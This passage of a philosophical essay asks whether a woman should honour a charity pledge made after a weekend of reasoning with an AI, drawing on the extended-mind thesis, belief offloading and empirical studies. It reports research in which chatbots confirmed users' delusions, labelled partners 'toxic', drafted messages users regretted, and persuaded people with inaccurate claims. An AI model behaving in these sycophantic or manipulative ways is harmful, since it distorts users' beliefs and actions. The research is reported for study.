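Ines has no certificate for the moral part of her argument, but she still has the transcript. She could treat it as a letter from a well-informed adviser, which she can believe or ignore. Clark and Chalmers (1998), however, argue in *The extended mind* that a written record can be part of its owner's mind. If the transcript is such a record, Ines may still hold the beliefs in it, and the AI system may have been part of the mind that made the pledge.

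### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto hears about it too. He has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a memory does for her.

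One could object that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a step that explains nothing, since nobody says that Inga only believes the address is in her memory. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. On their view, the two men have different beliefs, although they differ only in what is written in their notebooks.

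They make a separate claim about thinking, which is easier to accept. Tetris players have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers think that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen. The arrangement can be temporary. They imagine people plugging an extra memory module into the brain when they need one, and count whatever it does while connected as the person's own cognition. (They listed themselves in order of how strongly they believed all this, with Clark first.)

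### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing. The first is that he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant. Ines managed without the transcript for over forty years and has read parts of it since. Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to credit Otto with a lasting belief if he had looked up the address once in a guidebook, and one long weekend with an AI system is more like that single lookup.

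Otto can also get at the information easily. Ines can find her conclusions in the transcript, but she can't get her reasons back from it. Clark and Chalmers discuss Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and think she still believes whatever she can retrieve. They would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. Ines would need the AI to take her through the argument again, so she resembles Lucy in the psychotherapist case.

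Otto automatically trusts what he reads in his notebook, whereas Ines rereads her conclusion and wonders whether it is true. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that careful users of language models should fail this condition of automatic trust, because the models' answers need checking. It describes a well-used model as "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this gives a careless user who accepts every answer a better claim to an extended mind than a careful one. If Ines trusted the transcript without question, though, its conclusions might count among her beliefs and still be unjustified.

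Finally, Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did. Ines comes closer to meeting this condition than the others, since she accepted her conclusions on the third evening, but it is the one Clark and Chalmers doubt. They point out that people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever endorsing them. The condition also makes what someone believes today depend on her history, whereas they want it to depend mostly on features of the present. They suggest either dropping the condition or giving it a minor role.

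Past endorsement isn't enough to make something a belief. A teenage diary is full of opinions that its owner once endorsed and has long since given up. But it is risky to stop requiring past endorsement when somebody else can write in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone has tampered with, and leave the question open. The AI wrote much of Ines's transcript. She endorsed the conclusions and probably the steps she followed, but if she never read one of the paragraphs on page 212, it is hard to see how what it says could be one of her beliefs.

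A short note would have a better claim than the transcript to count as part of Ines's mind. If she had written on her phone that the worm treatment raises earnings, looked at the note whenever she thought about giving, and trusted it, she would be much like Otto, but she would have only the conclusion. Otto's notebook contains the museum's address but not how he learned it, and Inga may also have forgotten how she learned it. So the extended mind could explain how Ines still has her belief, but whether the belief is justified would still depend on the same questions about forgotten evidence.

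### Is the unaided Ines a reduced version of the decider?

The claim about thinking fits the weekend better than the claim about belief, because Ines and the AI worked on one problem together for three days. If that was a single process of thought, then the decider was Ines together with the AI. Clark and Chalmers accept that the self extends along with the mind, and regard Otto as a combination of a biological organism and outside resources.

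Suppose someone asks Otto where the museum is while his notebook is in the next room, and he says he doesn't know. He hasn't changed his mind about the address, and nobody would treat his answer as a second opinion. Clark and Chalmers say that a brief separation from the notebook doesn't remove his beliefs, any more than sleep removes Inga's. If Ines is like Otto, her failure to explain the pledge to her brother only shows that she has lost access to part of the mind that made it. An outsider who couldn't follow the argument might reasonably refuse to act on it, but a reduced version of the person who made the decision has more reason to go along with it, just as someone woken in the night has reason to follow the instructions she left by the bed.

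But unlike Otto, who normally has his notebook, Ines normally has no AI. If she is a reduced version of herself without it now, she was also one for the forty years before that weekend. Clark and Chalmers count an outside resource as part of the core of someone's mind only if the connection to it is reliable. The thesis therefore gives little support to a first-time user's pledge.

The comparison with Otto's notebook would give more support to someone who had used the same system every day for ten years, for budgets, letters and hard decisions. If a fault cut her off from it for a week, she would be wise not to cancel anything important until it came back. A relative who pressed her to cancel during that week would be taking advantage of her. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If so,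 a company that withdrew her system might owe her more than a refund.

Even for Ines, the thesis only establishes whose decision it was. People often have good reason to reverse decisions they made when their brain was working normally, but they can't disown those decisions by blaming part of their brain. If the AI was part of the mind that made the pledge, Ines likewise can't disown it by blaming the AI.

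### How an AI system differs from a notebook

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI can make suggestions. Suppose Ines typed that she would like to do more for strangers, the AI replied with a plan to give away a fifth of her income, and she adjusted the plan and accepted it. She didn't have the plan in mind beforehand, but she didn't simply take it over either. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the word "midtended" for hybrids like this, which fall between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes.

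This weakens the comparison with Otto. If the AI tended to recommend large gifts, the combined decider had a tendency that Ines never had on her own. It doesn't automatically follow that the AI is outside her mind, though. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people, such as a spouse on whom someone depends heavily or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, can hold some of our beliefs for us.

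An AI system can also change between sessions. The transcript stays the same, like a notebook, but it only records the thinking, and Ines can't question it. The model did some of that thinking, and by the time she reopens the conversation, the company may have replaced that model with one that might explain the pledge differently or advise against it.

A saved AI conversation may also reflect other people's purposes. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, discusses an observation by Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, that people searching online choose from menus and rarely ask what is missing from them. Somebody looking for things to do in a new town may think her own preferences led her to an activity, when the design of the search page influenced her more. Carter concedes that every choice comes in some frame, but the frames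 in technology reflect the interests of its designers, and sometimes deliberate manipulation. A spouse has interests too, but one usually knows what they are. Ines may have no idea whether the AI company gains anything when its users give to charity.

Clark returned to the subject in 2025 with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that they see a convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents to help them answer. They illustrate it with Digital Andy, a chatbot that retrieves philosophical material this way, and ask whether it counts as an extended system. Here the chatbot is in Otto's position and the documents are its notebook, so the answer wouldn't settle whether a chatbot can be part of its user's mind.

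*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers a weaker idea, the "AI extenders" that Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed in 2019. An extender can add to a person's abilities even if she doesn't trust it automatically. Because it is adaptive and capable, unlike a notebook, her own abilities may atrophy, and she may become dependent on it or be manipulated through it. This describes Ines's weekend better than Otto's notebook does, but it gives the unaided Ines no special reason to defer, because she can doubt an extender like any other tool.

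### Belief offloading

Someone who saves her passwords on a computer has offloaded information. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes what happens when people offload the forming of a belief, and sets three conditions for it. The person must come to believe something partly because of how an AI system framed or recommended it. She must then reason from the belief or act on it, and her thinking and behaviour must stay in line with the system's answer after the conversation ends.

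In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which supermarket to use, and it recommends Waitrose, an expensive chain. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to seem posh to other people and to himself. Had he thought about what he cared about, he might have chosen the cheaper Aldi. Another user offloads only the search, asking for a nearby shop with good prices and good quality, learning how the two compare, and then picking Aldi.

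Ines meets the first two conditions, because the AI helped persuade her and she signed the pledge. After a week it is too early to say whether she meets the third. The first condition is very loose, though, since anyone who learns from a good teacher would meet it. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI system generates claims and doesn't merely pass on what somebody already believes. But a teacher who works out a new argument in front of a class also generates claims.

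Their distinction between delegating and offloading is more useful. A person delegates when she asks an AI to collect the arguments and then decides for herself. She offloads when she accepts a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps it because the AI keeps affirming it. On the third evening, Ines may only have delegated, since the AI found the studies but she followed the argument and judged it sound. Now that she has forgotten the argument, she would be keeping the belief largely because she reached it with the AI. A belief can apparently become offloaded through forgetting alone.

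Otto forgets his reasons too, but he learned the address somewhere else and accepted it before writing it in his notebook, so the notebook played no part in persuading him. Ines's record comes from the same system that helped convince her, so rereading it is a poor way to check whether she should have been convinced.

Guingrich and colleagues also point out that most users rely on a few models, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A mistake in Otto's notebook misleads only Otto, but friends who agreed with Ines about the worm treatment might all have got the idea from the same AI. Belief offloading is still a conceptual proposal, and nobody has measured how often it happens or how long it lasts.

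### What people retain of AI-assisted work

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much people remember of work they did with AI. They studied 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no help. The participants, students from universities around Boston, had twenty minutes to answer a question such as whether we should always think before we speak (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Scientific American).

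Afterwards the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from their essays. In the first session, according to Science Chronicle (2025), 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty and none quoted a sentence correctly. PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that two of the 18 people (11%) in each of the other groups failed. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. They later got better at quoting, perhaps because they had learned to expect the question.

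In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) find many faults with the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without help and unaided writers switched to ChatGPT, and the paper gives opposite quoting results for that session in two places. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence shows much about understanding. The study's researchers also asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the answers, which would have been more relevant to Ines than the quotations.

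The small sample doesn't explain the first session's result. With 18 people in each group, a gap as large as 15 failures against 2 would arise by chance only about three times in 100,000. It is less clear what the gap means. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those who had no help, so outside help in general can't be the cause. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* mentions that some of the ChatGPT users' later work was mostly copy and paste, and people who barely read the text they paste learn little of it to begin with. Ines, by contrast, argued with the AI for three days and could follow the reasoning at the time. Kosmyna herself, in an interview that *Scientific American* reprinted from *Nature*, warned that the study can't show what habitual use does to people's thinking.

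A larger experiment tested whether people remember which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, gave 184 British and American adults eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of a few words each, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They did half of each task alone. For the other half they had to copy their answers from a chatbot. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from. These are the estimated chances of a correct answer:

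| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them claimed the idea as their own. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and those who were more confident were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right.

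The design may have encouraged this mistake. The test showed people the sentence but not the original idea, so they could recognise their own wording and infer that the idea was theirs too. That would also explain why they did better when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. But people make the same inference outside the laboratory. If Ines wrote the pledge letter in her own words, she may reread it in two years and remember the whole plan as hers. The belief would then feel more like her own, and, like Brown with her history textbook, she wouldn't know to doubt it if its source proved faulty. She would probably remember who first suggested giving away a fifth of her income better than she would remember who suggested one of forty short ideas about phishing and plastic, but she is less likely to remember who supplied each step of the argument.

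*Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a milder version of Ines's trouble. While working on a thesis, Adhikari spent hours questioning AI systems and came away with a vivid feeling of having researched something, but couldn't explain it or act on it independently. The paper proposes that people feel they know more as the answers get more fluent and novel, but actually know more only when they put the material together and recall it themselves. Nobody has tested this model, but it suggests a simple precaution. Ines could have closed the AI on the second evening and tried to explain the argument to her brother then. If she had failed, she would have learned before signing that she didn't understand it.

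### When a borrowed belief becomes one's own

Suppose Ines remembers exactly what came from the AI. On Carter's account of intellectual autonomy, the belief about earnings can still be hers. Someone who refused all help with her thinking would be independent but would know very little. An autonomous person can rely on other people and on technology, as long as she keeps the ability to direct her own thinking.

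Carter explains the difference with the philosopher Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, who has a thermometer in his head without knowing it. The thermometer gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, but he deserves no credit for them. If he discovered it and came to appreciate its reliability, he could take credit, even though the same device would be producing the same beliefs. Carter adopts this requirement from Duncan Pritchard and calls it cognitive ownership. The person has to recognise, on respectable grounds, that the aid is reliable. She needs a rough idea of what it is reliable at, but she doesn't have to know how it works.

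Those grounds can't come from the aid. Carter borrows a thought experiment from Michael Lynch, in which people have had smartphones wired into their brains for generations. When the network fails, they are as lost as someone who has suddenly gone blind. Carter argues that they didn't own their beliefs even while the network was running, because they had let their other ways of finding things out decay. They could check the implants only by consulting the implants. If they had kept up other methods and used them to test the implants, they could have relied heavily on the implants without losing their autonomy.

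Ines does fairly well by this standard, because it doesn't require her to reconstruct the argument. She does have to know, from a source other than the AI, that the AI is reliable on questions like this one, and to have some idea of how it might steer her. If she didn't check its reliability before the weekend, she can still do so now by testing it on questions that economists have already settled. Mr Truetemp becomes entitled to his beliefs when he learns about the thermometer, and Ines could likewise become entitled to hers a month late.

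Carter sets two further conditions for counting an aid as part of a person's own thinking. The aid must be regularly available, which rules out a smart drug taken now and then, and the person must normally trust it without scrutiny. Ines's single weekend fails the first condition. But neither condition seems necessary for owning a belief. A patient who sees a specialist once, after checking that the specialist is competent, can surely call the resulting belief about her knee her own, though nobody would say the specialist had become part of her mind.

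The new ranking of values is harder to own in this way. Carter notes that moral autonomy may call for a different kind of ownership, and Guingrich and colleagues ask whether offloading a moral commitment makes sense. Ines can compare the AI's answers about earnings with published results, but there are no such results on whether strangers should come before family. She could still make the ranking her own by thinking about it without the AI and finding that she agrees.

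The pledge doesn't have to pass any of these tests. If the charity has hired the nurse, Ines owes the charity much the same whether the gift was her idea or the AI's.

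## Chatbot users and what they later disowned

Ines is invented, but there is some evidence about real people who made up their minds with an AI system. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Some users almost immediately disowned what they had done, while others went on believing false things. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, so it is partly a company's study of its own product.

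They wanted to know how often a conversation "disempowers" the user, meaning that her beliefs become less accurate, her value judgements stop reflecting her own values, or her actions stop matching those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, an AI convinces her that the forest is only scrubland. In value-judgement distortion, it gets the facts right but pressures her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, against what she cares about. In action distortion, she cares about the forest but is short of time, and submits an AI-written comment that misstates her view.

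Deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowerment, since a patient who relies on her doctor gives up some control and may still get exactly what she wants. Because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values, the researchers mostly measured each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. A small model first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding. A larger model then rated the remaining 110,000 or so from none to severe, and no researcher read them. On 50 other conversations, the larger model matched a person's rating about three times in four and was within one level 96% of the time.

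| Kind of distortion | Typical pattern | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a false or unfounded belief | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The AI rules on what is right or who is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The AI writes the messages or makes the choices | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it can exceed the one before it.)

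About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Ines's weekend could easily have qualified. Under the rating scheme, financial decisions involving more than $10,000 or a fifth of someone's assets are high-stakes, and a single very confident verdict from the AI on a high-stakes choice can be enough for a moderate rating. But if the AI had only agreed with values she already held, that would not count as value distortion.

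### Two groups of about fifty

The rates in the last column work out to roughly 720 conversations with signs of distorted belief and 270 with signs of distorted action. Sharma and colleagues used software to group similar cases, and they describe one group of each kind, with about 50 cases in each.

One group of users had come to believe that dead people were alive and stalking them, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that someone was secretly in love with them. They told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or became isolated. Most continued to voice these beliefs and expressed no regret.

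In the other group, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately. They said "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and felt that they had been playing someone else's game. (To protect privacy, the software produced illustrative quotations, not exact ones.)

Part of the contrast between users who regretted AI-written messages and users who kept their distorted beliefs comes from how the researchers found the cases, so it doesn't by itself show that people can recognise borrowed words as foreign but not borrowed beliefs. Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify distorted actions, so a user who sent an AI-written message and was delighted with the result would not have counted. We therefore can't tell from the study how often people regret such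 messages. The researchers identified distorted beliefs by signs such as acting on a false idea, which people may or may not regret. The finding that most of these users kept their beliefs is therefore more informative.

All the evidence also comes from within single conversations. The users with regrets had gone back to the same chat to complain, and the believers were still talking to an AI that had been agreeing with them. Unlike Ines, nobody in either group was looking back after a week without the AI.

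### Why the study found no distorted values

Sharma and colleagues warn against reading much into the empty cell in the table, because their method could detect distorted values only if a user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A user might regret adopting a moral view but never go back to tell the AI. She might also not recognise the harm for years, as people sometimes "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only much later.

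The researchers refined their tests for distorted beliefs and actions on a handful of real examples, but they couldn't find an example of distorted values to refine that test on. The values test did flag some conversations in a separate set that users had rated, and users had rated those conversations poorly. Without a confirmed example to compare them with, it is hard to know what the test had picked up.

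The conditions for such a change were present. In the more serious cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, Claude told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", and they rarely pushed back. If some of them came away with new standards for how people should treat each other, their approval of the conversation could be self-validation, as Larry suspected Kelly's was. Ines's new ranking of values could have come about in the same way, and her lack of complaint is almost no evidence that it is her own.

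### Regret and approval as tests

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 of these ratings from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, whatever the kind of distortion. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values, but above average when there were signs that she had adopted a false belief.

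People who rate chatbot replies may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. But if they disliked having an AI decide things for them, their ratings should have shown it. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions like "what should I do?", and accepted the answers with little argument. Approval at the time is therefore a poor sign that a decision was sound.

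Later approval is no better if it depends on the same belief. The people who sent messages had an advantage because they often got a reaction that Claude had no part in, such as the other person blocking them or the quarrel getting worse. Someone who thinks a secret agency is watching her rarely gets such a clear answer, since she can attribute a lack of evidence to the agency's skill at hiding.

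Even when a message gets a reply, the sender may regret the outcome and not the decision to send it. A message that someone wrote without a chatbot and meant can also end in rejection. "It wasn't me" is a more useful complaint than "I regretted it instantly" because it concerns whether the message expressed what the sender thought, and she could have made it before any reply arrived.

Ines would probably wince at the first payment even if the gift were wise, so wincing tells her little. It would mean more if she reread her pledge letter before paying anything and found that it gave reasons she had never cared about. If she feels no regret after a year, she should ask whether anything that year could have caused it. A year in which she read several independent studies of the treatment tests her decision much better than one in which she occasionally asked the same AI whether she had done the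 right thing.

Regret also does not change what other people are owed. Someone who receives a break-up message may cancel a lease because of it. The sender can explain that a chatbot wrote the message, but she chose to send it and may owe the recipient more than an explanation. The charity that hired the nurse is in the same position as the recipient.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Talking to an AI can weaken false beliefs as well as feed them. Other researchers have followed people for months after such conversations. In the best-known early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with a chatbot made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed, and the effect was still there two months later.

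Political opinions seem to revert faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI systems that were trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

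The AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were broadly accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6, and that 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

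The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more convincing than before. The errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap only a little. When the researchers made the AI write replies as short and as slow as the debaters', its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

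The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

One of these experiments closely resembles what happened to Ines. Participants talked either to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers instructed the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation had a detectable effect.

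Participants had a pound at stake rather than a fifth of their income, and most talked for minutes rather than days. Still, someone who signs a long-term pledge straight after such a conversation commits herself when its influence is strongest. If Ines had agreed to a single payment and left the rest of the decision until spring, she could have found out how much of her enthusiasm would last.

A belief could fade even if the argument for it was good, and false beliefs can survive, as they did among the users who thought they were under surveillance.

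### Confidence when the AI is wrong

Researchers can see directly whether using an AI improves people's judgement when the problems have right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this at the Wharton School with questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

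In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven questions alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The chatbot had secret instructions to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Those with access used it on just over half the questions.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
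| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Afterwards, people with access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who had received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

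About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people who could use it got roughly 51% right. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12. People without access overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points, and people with access did so by about 26.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Their data can't fully separate surrender from honest error. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already find tempting, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. Many who followed the bad advice may have thought about it and made a mistake they would have made without it. But accuracy fell 14 points below that of people working alone, so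 the chatbot must have led some people away from a right answer or stopped them from finding it.

In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without payment or feedback. Ines had no such feedback in three days. She would not have learned from the conversation on the first evening that she had just accepted a bad argument, so nothing prompted her to be more careful on the second.

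Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after each question. When a chatbot was available, they were somewhat more likely to be right on questions where they felt surer. But on average they were as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

### Amplified or merely influenced?

An AI could make someone's conclusions more accurate without making her a better thinker. At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would have raised people's scores from 46% to about 67%, even if they followed it just as uncritically. People would have done better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be sensible. So whether these people were amplified depended mostly on the chatbot, and they could tell very little about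 that from using it.

In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for whichever position the researchers assigned it. A participant who was convinced had learned that the AI was good at arguing, but hardly anything about whether it was right. She was influenced without being amplified, even if the position was correct. The same is true of the users who sent messages they regretted. Claude helped them write, perhaps well, but there is no sign that it helped them decide what they wanted to say.

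If Ines's amplified self was like one of these people, the case for deferring to it fails. She can't find out by recalling how the weekend felt, because participants in the 2026 persuasion study felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). AI advice may also make people less willing to admit they don't know something, which removes a useful warning sign. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If Ines never felt unsure that weekend, the AI's advice could be the reason.

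She could learn more by checking twenty of the AI's factual claims, picked at random from the transcript. If the AI had the average error rate in the 2025 experiments, 16%, she would find six or more errors only about 9% of the time. If it had the 30% error rate of the most persuasive combination, she would find that many about 57% of the time. Six errors would be a good reason to suspect that the AI had been better at persuading than at informing. Few errors would reassure her about the facts it gave her, but not about any it left out.

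Ines could also test how easily the AI can persuade her of the opposite. A friend could set up a new session and instruct the AI to make the best honest case for keeping the money, and Ines could spend as long on it as she did on the original argument. If she ends up equally convinced that she should keep it, her conviction on the third evening is very weak evidence. If she barely changes her mind, that counts somewhat in favour of the pledge, although people also tend to stick with the first case they hear.

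This second test also helps with her ranking of values, for which she has no published results to look up. The transcript helps too, if she reads it for how the conversation went rather than for the argument she can no longer follow. Sharma and colleagues have published their scheme for rating conversations, and much of it covers things anyone can see: whether the user kept asking for a verdict, whether the AI gave one confidently or asked what mattered to her, and whether she ever objected. Ines can find where she first mentioned her family's security. If the AI took the point seriously and she changed her mind only after several exchanges about it, she at least had a chance to defend her old ranking. If it told her that putting strangers first was the mark of a good person, and she thanked it and moved on, she has little reason to defer to what she decided that evening.

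## AI advisers and the authority of a better-informed self

The AI systems in the persuasion experiments served the researchers' purposes, not the participants'. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang 2025) instead proposes a personalised AI adviser that helps people live better by their own standards. It would tell a user roughly what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be. If Ines had spent her three days with such an adviser, she would seem to have a much better reason to defer to what she decided.

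Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, prefers a personalised adviser to a generic one with a fixed creed. A user would have little reason to choose a utilitarian chatbot unless she already leaned towards utilitarianism, and if she began to doubt it, the chatbot could only defend it. A personalised adviser would use interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of her online activity to model both her current self and her aspirational self. It would then give the advice it predicts will bring her closer to her aspirational self. Suppose that self is a strict vegetarian. If a homestay host offered her meat and she asked whether to eat it, the adviser would suggest declining.

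### Which values should the adviser keep?

She might answer that she doesn't recognise the person the adviser has described. Lang gives three explanations. The adviser may have been wrong about her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold an ideal but disown it because it is hard to live up to. He calls the difficulty of responding correctly the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps the values she began with and can't follow a real change of mind. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now, and may help her excuse every lapse.

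"I never believed that" suggests a faulty model, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but neither statement is much help if she is mistaken about herself. Lang discusses a utilitarian who gives up the theory after his adviser's recommendations prove very demanding. He may have discovered that he never accepted such a strict view, or he may be calling it too strict because he doesn't want to do what it requires.

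Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the user and the adviser question each other and both must give reasons. The adviser can't veto a change in the user's values, but it doesn't update its models until the user has supported the change, and it asks for more support if the change is large, abrupt and poorly explained. The user has to show only that she really holds her new values, not that they are right. The adviser might ask the former utilitarian how he felt when it suggested the donation, and whether he had risen to such demands before. Feeling that he had betrayed himself would suggest weakness of will, while feeling distant from his old ideal would suggest a real change. Someone worried about money could easily feel both, however, and Lang hasn't tested any of this on users.

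Suppose Ines had used such an adviser for years. On the third evening it would have questioned her closely because her new ranking was a large and sudden change, which would have been a useful safeguard. But if her answers had satisfied it, her aspirational self would from then on have put strangers first, and her doubts a week later would have looked to the adviser like the utilitarian's excuses. If her answers hadn't satisfied it, the pledge would have looked like the lapse. Its advice about the same doubts would therefore have depended on how well she had argued on one evening.

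She would still fare better with Lang's adviser than with Schrage's charter, which would have made her say which assumption or trade-off had changed. She could tell the adviser that she no longer puts strangers first, without finding a flaw in the argument. If she wasn't sure whether she still put strangers first, the adviser would keep its models as they were at the last update until it had more evidence. It would be safer for it to treat both rankings as possible in the meantime.

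Lang notes that the user can't be free to revise the rules by which the adviser judges changes, because the adviser would have to use the old rules to approve the new ones and would then lose its authority for having approved them. However closely the adviser follows the user's values, its designers will have decided what counts as a legitimate way of changing those values.

### Lonnie and his better-informed self

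Philosophers described such advisers long before anyone could hope to build one. According to ideal adviser theories, a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) quotes Peter Railton's influential version. Railton's adviser knows everything about the person and her situation, grasps it vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The person's good is what this adviser would want her actual self to want.

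Railton illustrates the idea with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. Michael Smith uses a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do, and stresses that the ideal self is an adviser, not an example to copy. In a case he adapts from Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost so badly that if he went near his opponent, he would hit him. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave.

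These theories seem to give the amplified Ines authority. She knew more than Ines does now and may have reasoned better, and if a fully informed self determines what is good, a better-informed self looks like the next best thing. (Smith's theory fits the pledge better than Railton's, since a large gift to strangers might be the right thing to do without being good for Ines.)

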